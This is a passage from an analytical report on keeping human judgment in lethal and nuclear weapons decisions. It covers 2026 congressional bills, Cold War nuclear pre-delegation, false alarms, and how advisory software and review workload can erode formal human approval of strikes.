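Several other senators had introduced bills in the same few weeks. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting, which would cover the planning before an order, but the committee left this out. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), by Adam Schiff of California, would set design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), on human judgment in the use of force by autonomous weapons, and the committee adopted substantial parts of it. The committee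 also took up a proposal by Kelly and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, to have the Pentagon study whether troops who use AI lose essential skills. The study could be important because operators can take manual control only if they still know how to do the job.

One of these texts shows how difficult it is to put "appropriate" into a statute. The U.S. Senate (2026) bill text on Coons's website, apparently the Coons–Reed bill, divides "appropriate levels of human judgment" into two levels. Level 1 means that a weapon poses little or no risk to human life or safety if it fails to act as designed, and Level 2 means that the risk is moderate to high. These levels of danger could sensibly determine how much judgment a weapon needs, but they do not describe what the person exercising that judgment has to do.

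The House committee approved its own version on 5 June, which instructs the Pentagon to update its policy with many of the same issues in mind but leaves the details to the department. A conference between the two chambers could easily adopt the House approach, which would let the Pentagon write the rules.

By early December 2026 the act was not yet law, though POGO, a watchdog group that follows the Pentagon, described it as "almost done". The Senate's provisions were therefore not yet binding, and the ban on machines deciding to launch nuclear weapons remained a proposal.

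Congress has had more success with procedural requirements. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to form a committee of senior officials to set policy on the risks of advanced AI, and to develop a standard assessment for the models it uses. Another legislative text, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, amends the US Code to require notification when the Pentagon waives the review of an autonomous weapon. Neither measure reserves a decision for humans, but the notices would at least show how often the department skips the review.

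### Changes outside the United States

Other governments have revised their positions less openly. They tend to add a new text and leave the old one in place, so it can be hard to tell whether anything has changed.

Britain's 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". The Ministry of Defence's November 2024 rules on military AI use the phrase "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove. Oversight is a weaker word than control, since a person can oversee a process without directing it. But the ministry did not withdraw the 2022 paper, and the newer rules are supposed to operate within it. NATO's principles on military AI, revised in July 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" without specifying that the judgment must be human, and add that "clear human responsibility shall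 apply".

China's wording moved in a similar direction, from human "control" in Lima in 2024 to "ultimate responsibility" in the 2025 white paper. But the white paper covers many more weapons, and China has not withdrawn the Lima statement, so the new wording adds to the earlier reservation rather than weakening it.

The 2021 coalition agreement in which Germany rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons lapsed when the coalition collapsed in November 2024, although no one repealed the rejection itself. Germany's 2022 proposal at the United Nations still commits it to much the same position, but a treaty proposal is a weaker commitment than a programme of government. Japan's 2019 statement shows no comparable change.

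Russia has had little to withdraw, since it had already objected in 2024 to several of the terms it later helped remove from the UN text. The United States changed its position more. Three months after Trump repealed the US framework, it helped cut human review of AI-selected targets from the same text.

### Loosening, or accountability?

Critics of the American changes see a government dismantling its own limits. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that Memorandum 11 pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and gives agencies little guidance on how to protect them. The Pentagon's position, as an official described it to NOTUS, is that humans remain responsible and that this responsibility belongs in the chain of command.

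Relying on commanders has some advantages. If every strike requires a signature, the people signing may approve everything. A commander who expects to answer for a weapon's mistakes has a reason to find out how often it makes them, and may also know better than an official in Washington how much checking an operation needs.

Commanders were already responsible before Memorandum 11. The law of war and the existing directive both put duties on the people who authorise and use weapons, and the memorandum itself states that commanders "shall remain responsible and accountable" for the obligations it lists. It repealed duties that had existed alongside that accountability, such as having trained staff oversee casualty estimates that AI produces, but it did not shift accountability to commanders. Judging by the public texts, the critics are right about the memorandum. Their case is weaker on the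 weapons directive, since the 2023 version apparently remains in force and the Pentagon could still strengthen it.

Accountability also depends on establishing afterwards what a person decided. Suppose the swarm in Just Security's example finds one of the scattered tanks in a village and kills civilians. The commander had approved an attack on a formation in open country, and Just Security notes that it is unclear whether or how anyone could hold that commander responsible for what the drones did next. With the records that the Senate draft requires, investigators could at least compare the commander's instructions with the software's recorded basis for striking. The 2024 framework would not have supplied those records either, so the Senate's requirement would be new.

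## Did the Cold War rule that only leaders could order a launch hold?

Most promises about AI and weapons are only a few years old, so there is little evidence on whether governments keep them. The American rule that only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons goes back to the 1940s, and the US government has declassified many of the papers that show how it worked. From 1956, presidents secretly authorised military commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency without a further order from the president, and one of those presidents told voters that the decision was his alone.

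### A rule meant to stop the bombing

President Truman had little to do with the order to bomb Hiroshima. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff, George Marshall, approved it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Under the order, the air force was to drop further bombs "as soon as made ready by the project staff". On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the head of the bomb project reported that a third bomb would soon be available. Marshall wrote back by hand that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". According to a cabinet member's diary, Truman said that day that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

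When NSC-30 put the rule in writing in 1948, Truman worried that "some dashing lieutenant colonel" might decide when to drop a bomb. The rule was easy to keep then because a civilian commission held the bombs, and Strategic Air Command, which would have dropped them, expected to need 40 to 45 days to get ready for war. By 1957 it needed two hours. The Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs, and a surprise attack could kill the president before he gave any order.

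### What commanders could do without asking

In February 1956 President Eisenhower asked the National Security Council to imagine a commander whose radar shows enemy bombers about to attack. Would the commander not use "every weapon at hand"? Warning and communications were so poor that waiting for an order might mean losing the force. That year Eisenhower allowed air defence units to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. These weapons were no small part of the arsenal. War plans called for thousands of them, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). (The Archive is a research group in Washington that gets government papers declassified.)

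Broader guidelines followed in 1957, and in late 1959 Eisenhower approved detailed instructions for the heads of Strategic Air Command and the European and Atlantic commands. He tried to limit their authority to use nuclear weapons. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes a meeting at which he objected that giving it to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that nobody else had seen them. The authority covered only major attacks and lapsed as soon as the commander could reach the president or a successor.

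But the attack did not have to be nuclear. If Soviet bloc armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the European commander could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate who could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in place, so they applied during the Cuban missile crisis. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reports that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara came to think the instructions were a mistake. In January 1963 he worried that a commander might take an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in March 1964 McNamara recommended renewing the instructions, and President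 Johnson did so.

That September, Bundy gave Johnson a summary of the renewed instructions, which covered four situations (*Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*).

| Situation | Did the commander have to try to reach the president? | What the commander could attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US by air or through space | No, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air |
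| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | No, on the same condition | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the US | Yes, with "every effort" | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces abroad or at sea | Yes, as far as the command's own survival allowed | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Bundy traced the looser rule for air and sea defence to Eisenhower's belief that nuclear weapons were much less serious when they hit only military forces. Still, when there was no time to telephone, this rule let an officer at a radar screen decide whether the country would use nuclear weapons. A false reading could have set off nuclear explosions over North America without the president knowing there was a problem.

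The orders for the loss of the president, codenamed Furtherance, were the most extreme. According to the National Security Archive (2018), they applied if the Soviet Union attacked by surprise, nobody could reach the president or a successor, and someone had confirmed a nuclear explosion on American soil. Commanders could then attack every country allied with Moscow or Beijing. They had to spare only one communist state, Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, reads the orders more broadly, as also covering a conventional or accidental attack. The censored texts don't show which reading is right.

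Even the line of succession was loose. According to notes from a March 1964 meeting, Defense Secretary McNamara would have the power to order a launch if nobody could reach the president or vice president. There was no vice president that year, and the Speaker of the House was next in line by law.

In October 1968 Johnson's advisers unanimously asked him to change the instructions. Under the new version, commanders could strike only the country responsible, on a limited scale, and would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of the old version, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the change the next day, four and a half years after he had renewed the instructions.

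### What the public heard

Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, made pre-delegation an issue in the 1964 election. Less than six months after approving the pre-delegation instructions, Johnson (1964) responded in *Remarks in Seattle on the Control of Nuclear Weapons* that control of the weapons "rests solely with the President" in "all foreseeable circumstances".

The policy might still be consistent with the rule, since a president who delegates authority in advance has arguably made the decision. The speech was inaccurate even so, because the instructions listed four circumstances that officials had plainly foreseen. Six days later, Bundy told Johnson that his position was inaccurate and open "to the charge of deception", and suggested admitting that instructions existed for special emergencies. Johnson did not correct the record, according to the National Security Archive.

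The instructions stayed secret for decades. The earliest published reference that Burr identifies is a historian's article from 1983. Voters could not check Johnson's statement against the documents until the first ones came out in 1998, 34 years after he made it. The government released Eisenhower's instructions in 2001, eight years after the Archive requested them, but withheld some passages, apparently because the Pentagon objected that they related to current war plans.

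### Locks, codes and eight zeros

In Truman's day, anyone who had a nuclear weapon and knew how to use it could set it off. In 1961 the United States began fitting permissive action links, electromechanical locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The locks helped enforce a rule that had until then depended on obedience. In Seattle, Johnson described the locks and the rule that at least two people must act together at each step from decision to launch.

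A lock stops only people who don't have the code. A general with secret authority to act when the president is dead needs some way to get the codes to use that authority. The locks could therefore stop a rogue crew, but they could not enforce the public rule that only leaders could order a launch if the president had approved a delegation. They also do less once a war has begun. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, the safeguards mainly prevent use before the president authorises it, and the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike.

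The land-based Minuteman missiles had a separate lock, which the crew opened from a panel in the underground launch centre. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that until 1977 the code was 00000000 and that every crew knew it. The Air Force denied this to Congress, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's manuals. According to the 1973 manual, the code switches "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions, and its launch checklist has no step for entering anything else. The crew only had to turn a switch beside the code switches. The 1978 version is the first to include a code that crews had to receive from outside. Blair also quotes Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, according to which the command needed to remove the code from the launch centres to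 end their "independent launch capability".

This last document makes Blair's case hard to reject. The Air Force may have meant that a row of zeros was a default setting and not a code, but whatever the digits were, the crews had everything they needed to open the lock. The change came about because Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by using fewer crews and to let one officer nap on duty, so it needed something to make up for relaxing the two-person rule.

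Submarines took longer to come under coded control. According to the Federation of American Scientists, their crews kept some technical ability to launch without outside codes until 1997, when the Pentagon finished installing a coded control device for their missiles.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union faced the same fear of losing its leaders, and in the 1980s it built a system called Perimeter to make sure that it could still retaliate. Most of what outsiders know about the system comes from Blair, who described it publicly in 1993, and from former Soviet officers, especially Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on it. In their account it worked in stages:

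1. In a crisis, the leadership or the General Staff switched the system on, which gave a preliminary permission to launch.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shock waves and radiation.
3. The system checked whether communication links with the General Staff still worked.
4. If there were explosions and the links were dead, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
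5. The officers fired command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

The Soviet military tested the system in 1984 and put it on duty in 1985.

The main dispute is about the fourth stage. Yarynich said that designers had considered a fully automatic version, the "Dead Hand" of popular accounts, and that the leadership rejected it. Other former officials described sensors that could trigger the launch by themselves, and Russia has never published the design. It is also unclear how free the officers in the bunker were to refuse. They would have had little information beyond the sensor readings and nobody left to call. Though in the loop, they would have been in much the same position as the person at the fire button.

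Yarynich made a serious argument in favour of Perimeter. Leaders who fear that a first strike will kill them have a reason to launch on the first warning, even a doubtful one. If they trust that somebody will retaliate after their deaths, they can wait to see whether the warning is real. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service.

### Britain's sealed letters

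In Britain, each new prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the four missile submarines, with instructions for what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. Before opening the letter, a commander would have to conclude that the government was gone, reportedly by checks that include listening for BBC Radio 4. The prime minister's options are said to include telling the commander to retaliate, hold fire, join an ally's forces or use their own judgment.

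A prime minister who orders retaliation makes a human decision, but without knowing who attacked or whether the attack was an accident. If the prime minister leaves the choice to the commander instead, a naval officer decides, which fits poorly with Britain's later promise of "human political control". No lock enforces either choice, because British submarines do not need a code from shore to launch.

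The British government has never hidden that the letters of last resort exist, only their contents, so the public knows that a submarine commander may have to act without a living prime minister. Americans in 1964 did not know that their own generals might have to act without the president.

### The minutes available

Pre-delegation and Perimeter were both responses to a short timetable. The table shows the current American timetable as the Federation of American Scientists describes it, assuming land-based missiles fired from Russia.

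| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Launch | Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rockets almost at once |
| Within minutes | Warning crews report how confident they are that the attack is real, and the president may get a call |
| About 10 minutes after launch | Ground radars can pick up the missiles in flight |
| Less than 10 minutes after the call | The president has to decide |
| About 1 minute after the decision | The Pentagon's command centre sends out the order |
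| 2 minutes after the order | The first American land-based missiles can fire |
| About 15 minutes after the order | Submarine missiles are ready |
| About 30 minutes after launch | The first warheads land |

The radars are meant to catch satellite errors, but they may not detect anything until half of the president's decision time has passed. The Federation warns that a president could order a launch before the radar data arrive.

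People also carry out the last steps of a launch, but the system is designed to limit their ability to stop it. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and any two crews can launch all of them, so that an order can still be carried out if a crew is dead or disobeys. Three crews, or six of the ten officers, could therefore refuse without preventing a launch.

### Three false alarms

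On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks, showed a massive Soviet missile strike. The same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Missile crews went on higher alert, and fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president aboard. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Someone had fed a test scenario into the live warning computer.

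On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, then many more, then none. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's sensors showed nothing, and the numbers on the displays changed in ways that didn't fit a real attack. A faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar had been putting the digit 2 into messages that normally reported zero missiles. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

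In the most famous case, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty on 26 September 1983 at the centre that received data from the Oko warning satellites. The system reported one American missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, because he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles and he distrusted the satellites. Physics Today notes that the ground radars also showed nothing, though they would not have detected missiles until some minutes later. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

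The claim that Petrov saved the world is overstated, and he reportedly never made it himself. It assumes that the Soviet Union would have launched on a warning alone, but Soviet forces mainly prepared to absorb an attack and then retaliate, and others above Petrov would have had to make any decision. Petrov also knew Oko's faults better than almost anyone. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) reports that he spent most of his time fine-tuning its software, and that the military had put the system into service before it was fully ready. An officer trained only to read the screen might have reported an attack.

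The 1979 alarm is better evidence of what protects against such errors. Petrov's reasoning would not have helped there, because the scenario was designed to look like a real attack. The officers caught the mistake because they could bypass the computer and check the sensors directly. They could do this in 1980 too, and that error was also crude enough to notice. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that AI systems pose a difficulty because people usually can't tell how they reached their conclusions.

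Three good outcomes cannot show that people are reliable in this role. If one of these alarms had led to a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it, so the surviving record was bound to look favourable. None of the three happened during a direct military confrontation, when officers would have been more likely to believe an attack was real. A person also caused the 1979 alarm. The cases do support giving people a second source of information and enough time to look at it.

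### Why the commanders lost their authority

The last formal pre-delegation apparently ended in 1992, according to the Federation of American Scientists, when the commander of NORAD lost the authority to use small nuclear weapons in defence of North America. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told the Federation that leaders had gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better technology made it easier to end pre-delegation, because warning satellites gave the president more notice, and aircraft could now relay the president's order or launch the land-based missiles if an attack destroyed the control centres.

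Burr was more cautious in 2012, writing that the public record does not show whether some pre-delegation survives. Plans to keep a successor alive may have replaced it. The public rule would not help in finding out, because it was the same before Eisenhower gave commanders their authority, while they had it, and after his successors took it back.

The fear behind the secret instructions remains. A government that fears an attack could kill the president or destroy the missiles in their silos can authorise others to order a launch later, or it can ask the president to order one before the warheads land. The United States has kept the second option. The National Security Archive (2019) reports that William Odom, an adviser in the Carter White House, recommended dropping the option to launch under attack, and that the government disregarded his advice. The Federation of American Scientists reported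 that General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2017 that a president's time to decide could be highly compressed.

Johnson's Seattle speech was misleading about who could order a launch, but it contained a better answer. If the weapons can survive a surprise attack, he said, "we give ourselves more time to confirm that war has actually begun". Missile submarines provide that time, but they cannot protect the president, so someone still has to decide in advance who gives the order if the president is dead.

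## How can an advisory system take over a decision that stays formally human?

An advisory system can take over a decision through ordinary changes in how an office works, most of which look like improvements at the time. The rule stays the same and a person still approves every action, but the outcome comes to depend almost entirely on the software. President Eisenhower gave nuclear authority to his commanders in writing, and historians eventually read the papers, but an advisory system can take over without any such document.

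In a hypothetical headquarters, an officer must approve every air strike before it goes ahead, and this rule stays the same throughout the example. Five officers are on duty at all times, and a decision-support system sends them recommended targets.

### What the officer sees

An advisory system can take over a decision by selecting the evidence that people see. Suppose a military headquarters uses software to go through drone reports, intercepted calls and patrol logs, and forward anything that scores above a threshold. Officers used to read this material themselves and argue about which items mattered. They can still refuse a recommendation, but they can't weigh evidence they never see. If the software identifies a truck as a rocket launcher from its shape and route, and the summary leaves out a clip of men unloading furniture from it, even a careful officer will probably approve a strike,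 because nothing in the summary gives a reason not to.

A technician who sets the system's confidence threshold also decides how much doubt to accept before killing someone. If the technician lowers the threshold from 90 to 80, the human reviewer receives more doubtful targets, in the same format as the others.

The US military had a near miss of this kind in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report, circulated across the military, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, and one of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war". The forces called off the operation after officials found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according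 to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026).

*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) stresses that this happened under direct human supervision. People read the report and made the plans, but they were all working from the chatbot's mistake. The White House still required a warning on intelligence reports based solely on AI, but that rule would not have applied if the analyst had contributed anything. The episode also supports human review, since officials did find the error. But a missile warning may not allow the time for a second look that an interception at sea does.

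### Options and defaults

An officer who is worried about the truck could order a strike now, wait until it leaves the village, follow it to a depot or send a patrol. If the software offers three munitions and three times of attack, the officer has nine options, but all of them are air strikes, which narrows the decision from what to do about the truck to how to bomb it. The officer is free to ask for something else, but has to think of it first.

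A survey experiment described in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) suggests how much the options people are given can affect their choice. Nearly 3,000 American adults read about a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States could win. A nuclear strike on a major city would end it sooner, with no further deaths of American troops. Among participants offered a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it to continuing the ground war. Among those offered one that would kill 2 million, 27.6 percent did.

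Participants then decided again with both strikes shown side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 percent, apparently because 100,000 deaths looked moderate next to 2 million.

Participants saw all the casualty figures and could always choose the ground war, so the longer list of options seems to have made nuclear use more attractive even though no information was hidden. But the experiment did not involve AI or real commanders, and because the same people answered twice, some of the shift may have come from reconsidering.

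Human staff also draw up the lists of options that leaders choose from, including the president's war plans. A commander can ask a staff officer why an option is missing, and the officer may remember rejecting it, but software that generates a list may leave no record of the options it didn't generate.

The headquarters then redesigns its approval form. Approving a target takes one click, but refusing it requires a written reason, which goes to a superior at the end of the shift. The headquarters sensibly wants to learn from refusals. But an officer who vaguely feels that the truck's route looks like a delivery round now has to turn that feeling into an argument, while a colleague with no opinion can approve in a second. The headquarters would break its rule if strikes went ahead automatically unless someone objected, because the officers would then only be on the loop. The new form has some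 of the same effect, although it fully complies with the rule.

Fear of blame can also lead officers to approve the system's recommendations. An officer who rejects a recommended target can expect questions if it was a real launcher and later kills soldiers, while one who approves a wrong target can say that the software recommended it.

### From twelve minutes to seventy-two seconds

At first the software sends 600 recommendations a day. With five officers on duty at all times, there are 7,200 officer-minutes in a day, or 12 minutes for each recommendation. Then the headquarters connects more sensors and the number rises to 6,000 a day, which leaves 1.2 minutes for each.

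Suppose that a tenth of the recommendations are wrong in both periods, and that the officers catch half of the wrong ones when they have 12 minutes for each recommendation but a tenth of them when they have 72 seconds.

| | 600 a day | 6,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each recommendation | 12 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Wrong recommendations per day | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong ones the officers catch | 30 | 60 |
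| Wrong ones the officers approve | 30 | 540 |

The workload has grown tenfold and the number of wrong approvals eighteenfold, from 30 to 540. If the officers had still caught half the errors, 300 would have got through, so haste caused the other 240. A headquarters that counted only the errors its officers caught would see an increase from 30 to 60 and might conclude that the review was working better.

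Fifty officers would have to be on duty at all times to give each recommendation 12 minutes again. Better software could also bring wrong approvals back down to 30 a day, but if officers still caught only a tenth of the errors, the share of wrong recommendations would have to fall from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent.

The commander may have good reasons to accept the higher volume, since some of the extra targets are real launchers and leaving them alone also gets people killed. But nobody has to decide openly that 72 seconds is enough. The numbers of sensors and staff determine that time, and different people may control each.

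### Lost skills and approval in bulk

After two years, the analysts who used to study the drone footage have moved on, and the headquarters hasn't replaced them because the software does their job. An officer who doubts a recommendation can reread the summary but has no other source to compare it with. More time would not help much, because the officer could only check whether the summary is consistent with itself. In the false alarm of 1979, officers could check the sensors directly, but they also needed people who could read them.

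How quickly military staff lose such skills is uncertain. A second source can also remain available but no longer be independent. If a neighbouring headquarters runs the same software on the same data, its agreement adds almost no evidence that the software is right.

Officers who have 72 seconds for each target will look for ways to save effort, and an obvious one is to approve targets by category. In the morning, for example, the commander authorises strikes on "rocket launchers in the northern sector with a score above 90", and the software identifies launchers that qualify for the rest of the day. Every strike belongs to a class that a human approved, so the headquarters can say it is still following its rule. But the commander made the judgment before anyone knew what each launcher looked like or who was standing next to it. This is close to pre-delegation, except that software identifies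 the cases the authority covers.

By this stage, an officer's signature on a strike shows who is responsible, but not that anyone weighed the evidence. Responsibility can improve an officer's decisions only if the officer can act on it, for example by slowing the queue or asking for the raw footage. China's promise of "ultimate responsibility" and the Pentagon's reliance on the chain of command would both hold in this headquarters.

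### A measure of real control

The headquarters needs a way to tell whether its officers still affect the outcome. The approval rate is a poor guide, since approving 95 percent of recommendations is correct if 95 percent of them are sound. The share of errors caught is not enough either, because an officer who tossed a coin for each target would catch about half of them.

A better measure of real control is how much more often people reject wrong advice than right advice:

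*real control = share of wrong recommendations rejected − share of right recommendations rejected*

Statisticians use the same subtraction to rate medical tests. A perfect reviewer scores 100 points. A reviewer who tosses a coin, approves everything or refuses everything scores zero, as does the person at the fire button.

Suppose the officers in the example refuse 5 percent of sound recommendations when they have 12 minutes, and 4 percent when they have 72 seconds. Their score falls from 45 points (50 minus 5) to 6 points (10 minus 4), even though a human still approves every strike.

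Calculating the score requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and in war nobody may ever find out. The headquarters could add known errors to the queue, as long as the officers can't recognise them as tests and somebody removes them before a strike. The score also covers only the recommendations that reach the officers. They could be excellent at rejecting bad targets from a list of air strikes and never learn that a patrol could have dealt with the truck. A low score means only that the officers are adding little, not that the strikes are bad, since the software might be very good.

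### Nuclear warning and planning

In nuclear command, volume matters mainly for the crews who sort sensor data, since a president does not have to make many launch decisions. But what those crews pass on, which options appear in the briefing and how much time is left can all reduce the president's part in the decision.

Little is public about the use of AI in nuclear command today. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that participants at a February 2026 roundtable said AI is already part of some components of nuclear command and control. They sorted its possible uses into eight kinds, including launch warning, planning, advice to the president and directing forces. The roundtable was an expert discussion, not an official disclosure, and it does not establish which of these uses are in service.

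The more specific accounts mostly concern the United States, and they describe modest uses.

- Early-warning systems detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and human operators interpret the results, as Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*.
- In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile.
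- The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans technology to combine data from satellites, radars and other sources, and to find connections that analysts might miss.
- The Pentagon is bringing AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks, according to Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*.

Scharre and Depp judge that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" to other military uses of AI, such as intelligence analysis and planning. Salem reports in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31* that in August 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, described the integration of AI as part of a wider modernisation. His description does not show that AI is going into the nuclear systems themselves. None of these accounts describes software that writes the president's options or takes part in a launch.

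Even so, the modest uses could affect the decision. A filter for false tracks spares crews many false alarms, but if it discards a real missile, the crew may lose minutes of warning. If a false track gets through, the crew may take it more seriously than they would have without the filter, because it has been checked.

Combining the data is riskier because if software merges the satellite and radar readings before an officer sees either, the officer gets one assessment instead of two that might have disagreed. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has warned that such a merged picture "may create false confidence", according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. The officer can guard against this only if the separate readings stay available and there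 is time to look at them.

The president's options could narrow in the same way as the officer's. If a program ranks the war plans and the briefing begins with the top one, a president with less than ten minutes to decide needs a reason to choose another plan but not to accept the first. The list might not include waiting. The survey on Iran suggests that a longer list isn't necessarily safer, because adding one strike option can make another look restrained. Slovic and Lin raise this concern about a current Pentagon review, which seeks to give the president more nuclear options in a crisis.

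Faster software could also shorten the time to decide, if commanders who receive an assessment earlier also expect a decision earlier. One panellist at the Federation's roundtable argued that slow responses can calm a crisis by giving diplomacy and other human channels time to work. Military leaders often want more speed, and Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports this view from the leadership of Golden Dome, the planned American missile-defence system. Speed is easier to justify there, since an interceptor fired by mistake does far less damage than a nuclear missile.

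AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely ever to let machines decide on a launch, but that AI already makes humans more likely to choose war, through arms races, miscalculation and machine speed. An article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that preventing AI from seizing control of nuclear weapons does little about the real risks of an unintended launch. The Federation of American Scientists suggests favouring lower-risk uses, such as maintenance, and preventing "function creep" into more sensitive ones.

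### The credit score that counted as a decision

In a case decided by European judges, a lender refused a loan to a German woman, known as OQ, after receiving negative information from the credit agency SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

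EU data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. If the only decision was the bank's, SCHUFA's software had not made one. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) rejected this reading. The judges held that

1. the word "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a credit score,
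2. the agency calculates the score automatically,
3. the score significantly affects the borrower, because the German court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

When a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself a decision. The judges also wanted to close a loophole, because if the score were only preparation, the agency would not have to explain it, and the bank generally couldn't because it lacks the information. After the ruling, such scoring is prohibited unless a law authorises it, a contract makes it necessary or the person explicitly consents. Even then, safeguards must apply, including a right to human intervention.

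Targeting software could create the same loophole. The supplier can point to the commander who approved the strike, and the commander may be unable to explain the score behind the recommendation. The ruling concerns credit scoring, but a government could apply a similar test to its armed forces. A tool would then count as making the decision if commanders almost always followed it. That test would cover much of the recommending software that the Pentagon's weapons directive leaves out.

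Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the ruling depended on a factual finding about what banks do with the scores. An army could produce similar evidence by logging recommendations and the responses to them. No such record exists for presidential launch decisions, so the only evidence would come from exercises.

The test also can't distinguish dependence from agreement. If the software is right 98 percent of the time and officers check every target thoroughly, they will still follow it in about 98 percent of cases. The difference matters less for credit scores, because the borrower deserves an explanation either way, but for a strike it matters whether the officers are checking or only signing. The measure of real control could show which they are doing. Officers who approve nearly everything are still making decisions if they reject wrong advice much more often than right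 advice, but the software is deciding if they reject both equally rarely.

If a tool's output is found to determine targeting decisions, requiring human intervention would be a weak remedy, because a human already intervenes and may not be making any difference. The finding would have to trigger something else, such as the senior review and testing that the Pentagon requires for many autonomous weapons.

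### When software enlarges human judgment

There is a good case that advisory systems can give people more control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* suggests that faster processing of satellite and radar data could leave decision-makers more time. Agahi describes how software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for sensor readings that indicate a fault. Software that checks for faults might have caught the faulty chip of June 1980. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also describes benefits in planning and predictive maintenance, as long as people still exercise their own judgment in critical decisions.

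Software can help most by marking its low-confidence recommendations. Suppose the headquarters system marks the 600 of its 6,000 daily recommendations with the lowest confidence, and these include 480 of the day's 600 errors. If the officers spend all their time on the marked recommendations, they have 12 minutes for each and catch half of the 480 errors. They approve the other 240, along with the 120 unmarked errors that nobody examined, so there are 360 wrong approvals a day instead of 540.

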